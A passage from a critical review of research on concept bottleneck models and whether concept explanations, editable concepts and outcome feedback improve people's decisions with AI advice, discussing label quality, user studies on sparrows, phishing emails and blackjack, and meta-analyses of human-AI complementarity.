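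*Show and Tell* (2025) asked people whether concept names fit. For each concept unit in a sample from its model, 25 people saw the five test images that activated the unit most strongly. They rated whether the images had something in common and whether the unit's name described it. The units scored significantly higher than units from an ordinary network, which a program had labeled afterwards. But looking only at the five strongest images is a lenient test. If striped birds usually stand in grass, the five strongest images for a unit that detects grass could also all show striped birds.

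### Where the concept labels come from

All these methods treat the concept labels as correct, but some concepts have no clear correct value. Bogani and colleagues chose their email and bird tasks partly because email concepts such as "operational tone" are matters of judgment, while the bird concepts are visible features. Their two labelers agreed less often on the email concepts than on the bird concepts.

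Disagreement also complicates the idea of leakage. A value of 0.7 for "operational tone" could mean that seven people in ten would say the email has it, which is information about the concept itself. But the definitions of leakage compare the model's value with a single yes-or-no label, so they would count this information as leakage if it helped predict the answer. The same applies to a value that reflects how thick a bird's stripes are. To tell such cases from real leakage, researchers would need finer labels, or labels from several people for each example.

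Many developers get their labels from AI models instead of people. Debole and colleagues tested this approach on three datasets that already had human labels. The table shows each model's precision (the share of the concepts it marked that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct concepts that it marked).

| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 53% / 58% | 97% / 90% | 92% / 66% |
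| Celebrity faces | 58% / 65% | 56% / 54% | 69% / 67% |
| Simple 3D shapes | 32% / 30% | 18% / 64% | 13% / 13% |

The images of shapes had the easiest concepts, such as color, but the worst labels. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on few such computer-generated scenes. All three models are small by today's standards. Newer ones would probably do better, but labeling a whole dataset with a large model costs more.

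Poor concept labels don't always lower the accuracy of the final answer, so developers may not notice them. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) trained several CBMs on the 112 bird concepts. The label-free CBM, which learns from CLIP's ratings, identified species almost as well as a CBM trained on human labels, yet its concept values had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The label predictor can identify species from any concept values that differ between them, even if those values don't match the concepts' names.

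Debole and colleagues propose a compromise called VH-CBM, which needs human concept labels for only a few hundred images. A general vision model places all the images in a space where similar ones are close together. A statistical method, the Gaussian process, then estimates the concepts of a new image from the labeled images near it. Its estimates become less certain the farther the new image is from the labeled ones. The system can use this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next. The table shows the results on birds with 340 labeled images, or 7% of the training set. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

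| Model | Human concept labels | Concepts (F1) | Species (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | All images | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary CBM | 7% of images | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Label-free CBM | None | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| CBM with labels from Grounding DINO | None | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| VH-CBM, using CLIP | 7% of images | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| VH-CBM, using DINOv3 | 7% of images | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The benefit was clearest for skin lesions, where the concepts were seven types of lesion. CBMs with AI-supplied labels had concept AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing. VH-CBM reached about 0.9 with the same number of labeled images as for the birds. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated on every dataset, meaning that a concept given a probability of 0.7 was present about 70% of the time. People need calibrated probabilities if they use them to decide which concepts to check.

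Much of VH-CBM's lead over the fully labeled CBM probably comes from the general vision models, which had learned from far more images. The lead doesn't mean that fewer labels are better. When Debole and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP's features with all the bird labels, the classifiers' concept score was about three points higher than that of VH-CBM with CLIP.

Few real datasets have concept labels, so researchers often can't tell whether a poor result comes from the labels or from the model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks that generate artificial datasets, for which researchers can choose the concepts and vary the quality of the labels. If a model still fails when the labels are perfect, bad labeling can't be the cause.

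## Do people decide better when they can see and edit a model's concepts?

When Koh and colleagues tested interventions, a program supplied the correct concept values. A person has to notice which value is wrong, know what it should be, and decide how much to rely on the model's new answer. Two teams have tested how well people do this.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran two studies. In the first, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs as showing either a malignant melanoma or a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw a CBM's diagnosis and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for changing its value. One of two groups also saw saliency maps. The model was right about seven of the ten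 photographs.

Seven of the doctors used the sliders to edit concepts. They made 93 changes in 32 of the 120 cases, and two of them made nearly 60 of those changes. Only 14 changes reversed the model's diagnosis. The doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every doctor had the AI, the concepts and the sliders, so the study can't show whether any of these helped. As a group, the doctors were more accurate than the model, but they might have done as well without it.

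The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 81.8% of the cases they left unedited and 65.6% of those they edited. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing brought trust closer to the model's 70% accuracy. But the doctors chose which cases to edit, and they may have picked the ones where they already doubted the model.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played one game of blackjack alone and then 14 with an AI that suggested moves. One model chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other did so 81.3% of the time because the researchers had trained it on cards with a different design. The concepts described features of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. The table shows how often players made the best move.

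| What players saw | With the accurate model | With the less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: players who edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: players who didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| The same with saliency maps: players who edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| The same with saliency maps: players who didn't | 83.4% | 83.5% |

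Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 used them, and about two thirds of their 243 changes were to the less accurate model. Players who used the sliders weren't significantly more accurate than those who had them but didn't use them (p = 0.195). Players who saw concepts without sliders did better than those who saw only the move in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.042), but the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

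Players agreed with the model more often on moves where they edited concepts (86.7%) than on other moves (77.1%; p = 0.041, again one-sided). However, this measure counts a match with any suggestion the model made before, during or after the edits, so editing gives a player more chances to match. Players edited concepts on only 60 moves. On those moves, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its last 83.3% of the time, a difference of four moves.

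Some of this trust was misplaced. If a player changes a concept that was correct, such as the total of her hand, the model suggests a move for cards she doesn't hold. Editing the accurate model's concepts tended to make its suggestions worse, while editing the other model's concepts improved them or made no difference. Furby and colleagues worry that people without expertise may follow the model too readily after editing its concepts. With the accurate model, though, the larger problem was that players relied on it too little. Players in every group would have done better by always following its original suggestion.

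Bogani and colleagues criticize the blackjack study for its small groups, of about 13 players each, and for its sliders. A card either is a ten or isn't, so it is unclear what a player means by setting "the dealer has a ten" to 0.4. They also point out that the study had no group that played without AI throughout. The study of doctors had no group without AI either, and no groups that received only the model's label or saw its concepts but couldn't edit them.

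### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues included all of these groups. The sparrow task had 342 participants. In the email task, 363 people judged whether ten messages were legitimate or fraudulent, with help from a model that detected concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". As with the sparrows, the AI classified eight of the ten correctly. The table shows each group's accuracy and its odds of a correct answer relative to people without AI.

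| Support | Emails: right | Emails: odds ratio | Sparrows: right | Sparrows: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | – | 73% | – |
| Label-only advice | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

People who were given the model's concepts did significantly better in both tasks than people without AI. They did only two to four percentage points better than people who were given just the model's label, and none of those differences was significant.

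Bogani and colleagues stress that label-only advice significantly improved accuracy on the emails but not on the sparrows. However, the odds ratios are almost identical, and the sparrow result missed statistical significance because its estimate is less precise.

On the emails the AI got wrong, people with fixed concepts classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people with label-only advice (p = 0.047). This is the most encouraging result for concepts, and it suggests that they reduced overreliance. But people with editable concepts, who saw the same boxes, had no significant advantage on these emails.

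The sparrow task shows no such protection. The published percentages imply that, of the birds the AI got wrong, people identified about 69% correctly without AI, 55% with label-only advice and 50% with fixed concepts. Rounding could shift each figure by up to five points. On the birds the AI got right, accuracy was 74%, 85% and 90%. The fixed concepts may have made people more willing to accept the AI's right answers, but they did not appear to help people spot its wrong ones.

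Some of the benefit may have come from the instructions. Everyone in the sparrow task saw three example photographs of each species, but only the people given concepts read which features indicate which species. Reading this could have helped them identify sparrows even if the boxes didn't. The same applies to the emails.

The sparrow groups were also less comparable than random assignment would normally make them. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% in the email study. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without AI, 38 had label-only advice and nine had editable concepts. These exclusions may have left the first two groups with unusually careful people, which would make concepts look less helpful than they are. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400,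 though they report the same results for those 400 alone.

### Does editing beat label-only advice?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs, and particularly the option to edit concepts, can improve accuracy beyond label-only advice. Neither study shows this when all participants are included. Their evidence is a second analysis of the sparrow data. Of the 86 people who could edit concepts, it leaves out the 30 who never did. This raises the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, and its advantage over label-only advice (79%) just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

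This exclusion breaks the random assignment, because the label-only group still includes people who would never have clicked on a box, and nobody can identify them. Those who didn't edit may well have been less engaged. The instructions asked people to correct the boxes they disagreed with even when they accepted the AI's answer, and a third of them never changed one.

The percentages also indicate that the people who never edited were probably weaker or less careful to begin with. The figures imply that this group got about 77% of the sparrows right. People with fixed concepts, who saw the same boxes but couldn't edit them, got 82%. Removing the non-editors would therefore raise the average even if editing had no effect.

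Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because excluding non-editors from the email study brought no comparable improvement. Their supplementary results weaken this argument. Excluding non-editors raised the group's odds of a right answer, relative to label-only advice, by about 36% for sparrows and 23% for emails. The rise for emails occurred even though people were no more accurate on the emails they edited (82%) than on the rest (83%). Self-selection could also be stronger in one task than in the other.

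We can estimate the effect of editing without excluding anyone if we assume that the option to edit makes no difference to people who don't use it. The gap between the fixed and editable groups then comes entirely from those who do. For sparrows, the editable group was one percentage point more accurate and 65% of its members edited, so editing raised their accuracy by about 1/0.65 = 1.5 points. For emails the estimate is zero. Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference between the sparrow groups runs from 30% lower odds of a right answer with editable concepts to 64% higher odds.

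Comparing the same people on different birds gives better evidence that editing helps. People identified 88% of sparrows correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. Among people who edited at all, the odds of a correct answer were nearly three times as high when they edited (95% interval 1.46 to 5.72), after adjusting for differences between people and between birds. General diligence can't easily explain that difference, but people still chose when to edit. Someone who clearly sees stripes that the model missed may correct that concept and also recognize the Savannah sparrow, which she might have recognized without editing.

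People were more likely to edit concepts the model got wrong than those it got right. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22% and 9%. About a third of people never edited, so those who did must have corrected roughly half of the wrong sparrow concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts.

It is less clear that editing helped people catch the AI's wrong answers, which is the main benefit expected of interventions. The AI got only two birds in ten wrong, so the improvement on those birds, from 60% to 65%, contributed one point to the overall rise from 83% to 86%. The improvement on the other eight, from 89% to 91%, contributed 1.6 points, although Bogani and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the birds the AI got wrong. Compared with people given just the AI's label, people who edited were significantly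 more accurate only on birds the AI got right.

Other ways of steering a model have had mixed results. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine-learning experts judged whether an image classifier was right. They were correct 73.6% of the time when they could choose which parts of the image it used and see its new prediction, compared with 72.7% when the explanation was fixed. *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) describes a more successful study by Mysore and colleagues, in which 20 people edited the concepts in a system that recommends documents, and its recommendations improved by 20% to 47%. Their edits were reliable because people know better than any model what they want to read, an advantage a novice doesn't have when identifying a sparrow.

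### Familiar tasks, vague concepts

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when people are unsure of the answer but can easily judge the concepts, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort. An email may meet neither condition, because people may have a firm opinion about whether it is a scam but no idea whether its tone is "operational".

The confidence ratings suggest that people were surer about the emails. They chose the highest rating for 25% of the emails and 12% of the birds. Compared with having no AI, editable concepts raised median confidence on the birds from 3 to 4, on a scale from 0 to 6, but made no difference on the emails.

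The email concepts were vaguer than the sparrow concepts and left out more of the information needed for classification. Given the correct value of every concept, the model's label predictor correctly classified 93% of test emails and all 59 test sparrows. A person who corrected every concept could therefore still get a wrong answer about an email. Bogani and colleagues had also removed the senders' addresses, because a suspicious address can reveal a scam and the model had no concept for it. In ordinary use, people would have that clue and might need the concepts even less.

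These explanations are plausible, but the experiments can't separate them because the two tasks differ in familiarity and in how objective and complete their concepts are. The odds ratios are also so similar that it isn't clear the results differ between the tasks.

Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the three AI groups in either task. After excluding non-editors, Bogani and colleagues found a difference on one of eight questions, the one about whether the system could do the task better than a novice. People who had edited concepts rated it lower than people with label-only advice, with medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows. Bogani and colleagues suggest that vague concepts reduce trust, but the rating was also lower in the task with clear concepts. Perhaps people who looked closely found mistakes, which would make their lower trust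 reasonable.

The display may have added to the doubt, because the boxes didn't show how strongly the model had detected each feature. The instructions warned that the same combination of boxes could therefore lead to different answers, but a volunteer who noticed this couldn't tell why from the screen.

### How many concepts people can handle

Bogani and colleagues cited an experiment on longer lists when they chose to use only six concepts. In that experiment, reported in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), 125 online workers looked at photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups marked whether each of 8, 16 or 32 concepts was present. A program turned their marks into a score for each of four possible scenes, and they guessed which scene an AI model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead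 of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people noticed | Median time per photograph | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often people's marks gave the model's prediction the highest score. The researchers chose photographs for which the correct marks would always do this. People's mistakes therefore led to a different scene in more than a third of cases, even with eight concepts. This is close to what would happen if people filled in a CBM's whole bottleneck themselves, and far from the perfect corrections in simulations. Marking concepts was also barely better than looking at examples, which took less time.

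Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked people to choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, where longer explanations accounted for more of the model's predictions. Of the participants, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The researchers therefore recommend using at most 32. Later work has adopted their figures. For example, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats eight as the number at which people are most accurate.

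There is little evidence for an exact limit on the number of concepts. Participants' accuracy in identifying the model's prediction hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody had to mark more than 32. They became worse at noticing concepts as the lists grew, most sharply between 8 and 16, so 32 is more likely the most that people say they will tolerate than a number they handle well. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists.

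A system could let people choose a shorter list of concepts. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) built models that predict from whichever concepts the user selects. They also collected people's selections for 900 bird photographs. Participants differed in which concepts they preferred and struggled to pick the most informative ones. Furby and colleagues took a simpler approach with the dermatologists, putting the 22 concepts in a scrollable list so that only some were visible at first. Hiding some concepts gives people less to read, but makes it easier for them to miss mistakes in those concepts.

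### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would teach every group the same lesson about which features point to which answer, including the groups with no AI or label-only advice. Any remaining advantage for the concept groups would come from the boxes. It would also have another group tick the same six boxes without AI, because going through a checklist may help by itself.

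Researchers could measure the effect of editing by requiring one group to confirm or change every box before answering, and comparing it with a group that sees fixed boxes. The analysis would have to include everyone, whether or not they changed a box. This would remove the self-selection that makes the present result hard to interpret, but it would test compulsory checking, while most systems would make checking optional.

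Studies need to vary people's familiarity with the birds separately from the vagueness of the concepts. Researchers could train half the participants to recognize the sparrows beforehand, then give half of each group clear concepts and the other half vague ones for the same birds. To measure overreliance well, they would also need to show each person more than two wrong answers from the model. Some participants should be people who make the decision being studied as part of their job.

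Such an experiment would need many more people than the 85 or so per group that Bogani and colleagues had. With ten items per person, a rough calculation suggests that about 270 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference, like the one between label-only advice and fixed concepts in the sparrow task. Detecting a one-point difference, like the one between fixed and editable concepts, would take more than 2,000 per group.

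## Do explanations add anything to the AI's bare advice?

The experiments by Bogani and colleagues were too small to show whether people decide better when they see a model's concepts than when they see only its answer. Other researchers have made the same comparison using highlighted words, written reasons or similar examples instead of concepts, some with many more participants. Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments, so they can detect effects that a single experiment would miss.

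### When the AI is no better than the person

In early experiments, people who got an AI's answer with an explanation made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made them copy the AI more often would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them judge the advice.

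Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people would gain nothing by copying it and could improve only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In two tasks, people decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. In pilot tests, people got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right, while the AI got 84%, 84% and 65%. Participants also earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

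About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with its confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which took one of three forms:

- reasons for the AI's answer only;
- reasons for its two most likely answers;
- an "adaptive" version, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it wasn't.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases picked by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote arguments of one or two sentences. After each answer, participants found out whether they had been right.

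Every group that had the AI's help achieved complementarity. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw reasons for the answer. No explanation did significantly better than the confidence score on any of the three tasks, and the researcher's highlights did no better than LIME's.

These averages combine two opposite effects. People who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better than people who saw only the confidence score when the AI was right, but worse on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

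The book reviews don't fit that conclusion. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw reasons did five points better than people who saw only the confidence score. Most people could classify the reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely less on the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes. The LSAT result also needs some caution, because the researcher wrote a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, and such arguments could be expected to persuade people.

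Explanations also had little to add to the AI's confidence score on the reviews. In each set, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so someone who double-checked only those would have looked at all but one of the mistakes. In the sparrow and email experiments, the label-only advice came without a score, so explanations had more room to help.

Few participants used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues coded written comments from roughly 330 people who had seen explanations. Of these people, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlights to read faster.

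Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with chatbot answers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a language model. Some answers came with the supporting details that chatbots usually add, which need not reflect how the model reached the answer. These details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers by less than the details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other, but that finding rests on three explanations, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

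### Explanations that a person can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that results are mixed because an explanation helps a person and an AI achieve complementarity only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. This builds on Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people check an AI when checking is easy. Fok and Weld add that most of the tasks researchers study don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation.

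Fok and Weld also use the example of a maze. The AI says whether there is a way through and draws a route, which is easier to check than to find. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which are hard to solve but quick to check once someone supplies a solution. Even in the maze, the check can only prove that there is a way through. If the AI's route crosses a wall, there may still be another route that works.

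A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only from seeing the shortest route to each exit.

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, and explains this by listing how much each fact contributed: +0.4 for age, +0.3 for earlier arrests and −0.1 for having a job. Even if the numbers describe the model's calculation exactly, a judge can't tell from them whether the prediction is right. Such feature-importance lists are among the most common explanations in these experiments.

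Whether people can verify an answer depends on the task as well as the format of the explanation. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show whether the review is positive overall, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

With perfect verification, even a poor AI is useful. If the AI is right in a share a of cases and the person solves a share h of the rest, together they get

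a + (1 − a) × h

right. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that identifies only 10% of images correctly and a person who identifies 80%. If she can recognize the AI's right answers, they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Without a way to recognize them, she would do best to ignore the AI.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't allow verification and the team didn't achieve complementarity. In five, the explanations allowed verification and the team achieved complementarity. In the other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the team achieved complementarity without verifiable explanations, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score.

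The pattern is less convincing than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and "verifiable" is partly a matter of judgment. In several of the 21 cases, the AI was also far more accurate than the people, which makes complementarity hard to achieve with any explanation.

But an explanation can help without letting anyone verify the answer, because it can expose a gross error. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, though she still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations have sometimes led to complementarity, but they expect this to be rare. An AI often has a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and it can also be right for a bad reason. The book reviews may be another exception, since people who saw the highlights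 caught more of the AI's mistakes even though the highlights didn't settle the answer.

The experiments by Bogani and colleagues also fit the principle poorly. Volunteers could have come close to verifying the AI's answer by comparing each sparrow concept with the photograph. Yet seeing the concepts seemed to help people catch the AI's mistakes only in the email task, where the concepts were vaguer. This is weak evidence against the principle, because each participant saw only two wrong answers and many may not have made that comparison.

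Fok and Weld also object to measuring reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose two borrowers submit identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. Measures such as RSR would count the same decision as good reliance in one case and overreliance in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. They would instead call reliance appropriate whenever the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time. Their objection is strong for predictions about the future but weaker for identifying sparrows, because a careful observer can often determine the species from the photograph.

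### What the meta-analyses found

To combine experiments that score performance in different ways, researchers convert each result to a common scale. The usual choice is Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD.

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups, and SD is their combined standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate the difference. On the beer reviews, the average score was 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score and 82% for people working alone, with standard deviations of 5 and 9 points. The combined standard deviation is about 7.3, so g is about 7/7.3 = 0.96. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

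Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several designs or outcomes, so the analysis has 370 effect sizes. In every row of the table after the first, a positive g means complementarity.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% confidence interval |
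|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better than person | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
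| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| With confidence scores | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| Without confidence scores | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two, human or AI, would have done alone. Working together went better on creation tasks, such as writing a text, than on decision tasks. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

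Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the biggest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following its advice. For identifying birds, people's accuracy rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, but they didn't test this directly.

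Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers give them less attention. However, the results with and without explanations mostly come from different experiments, which used different tasks and AI systems. Those differences could hide a real benefit of explanations or suggest one that doesn't exist.

The results also vary widely. I² estimates the share of this variation that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. It was 97.7% for the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.09, almost five times the average loss of 0.23. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are positive, and 95% lie between −2.4 and +1.9. The observed results are similar, with 140 of 315 effect sizes positive among decision tasks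 scored by accuracy. The average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a particular hospital or bank.

Comparing people who see explanations with people who get only the AI's answer, within the same experiment, better isolates the effect of explanations. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found 11 such comparisons. The average effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. But they counted confidence scores as explanations, so their average doesn't isolate what reasons or examples add.

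*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) had much more data, with 7,706 participants in this comparison. All the experiments used classification tasks. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16) over the AI's answer alone. The effect was statistically significant but very small. If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, it is about one point. An AI's answer with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the answer.

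Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). One reason for a worse rating was excluding participants after random assignment, which the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues also did.

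The effects of explanations varied much less than the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. I² was 50%, and it fell to 15% when Haag removed five unusual comparisons, while the average effect stayed at 0.10. Explanations therefore made little difference to accuracy in most experiments, rather than helping a lot in some and hurting a lot in others. They could still have changed how people relied on the AI. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, gains when the AI was right offset losses when it was wrong.

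Haag also compared types of explanation and found an effect of 0.11 for those that show which features mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the answer. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag didn't sort the explanations by whether people could use them to verify the answer, so the results don't test Fok and Weld's principle.

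Haag's studies also provide little evidence about models that are interpretable by design, because most of the explanations in them came from methods that researchers apply to an opaque model after it has been trained. For concept bottleneck models, the main evidence is still the few experiments described earlier.

### Learning from outcomes

In most of these experiments, participants never found out whether the AI had been right. They usually took part in a single session, without practice, and half of the effect sizes came from tasks with 30 cases or fewer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these conditions make collaboration look worse than it has to be. A person who sees outcomes can learn when to trust the AI. With explanations, she might also learn which reasons to distrust, for example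 by noticing that the sparrow model is often wrong when it relies on a white throat.

Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analyzed and recorded which experiments gave outcome feedback (telling participants the right answer after they decided). Only ten papers included such feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. A positive g means that the person and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. The estimated g was 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) when people had both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when they had explanations but no feedback.

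The evidence that these two situations differ was fairly strong, with a Bayes factor of 21. This means the results are about 21 times as probable if feedback matters in experiments with explanations as if it doesn't. Without explanations, there was no clear sign that feedback mattered. The evidence for an actual gain is weaker, since the estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues called human learning "crucial" in the title of their 2025 version, but they call it "promising" in the 2026 revision.

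None of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, paid people differently or used a different kind of AI, and any of these choices could have produced the better results. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. But this can't rule out the influence of characteristics that nobody recorded, or of several differences combined. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

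The experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows how this could happen. It is one of the ten with feedback, and by the paper's list it supplied more effect sizes than any of the others. Its participants achieved complementarity with explanations and feedback, but Bansal and colleagues had made this easier by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. Participants also did just as well with confidence scores and no explanation. The experiment therefore helped to make the combination of explanations and feedback look good, even though the explanations added nothing.

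Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, did assign feedback at random. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They first made all their estimates alone, then revised each one after seeing the AI's. Some saw no explanation, some saw which factors affected the model's predictions in general, and some saw which factors affected its prediction for that couple. After each revised estimate, half of each group also learned the actual outcome.

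Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved toward the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Feedback reliably increased this weight, while explanations didn't. But neither made people's estimates much more accurate.

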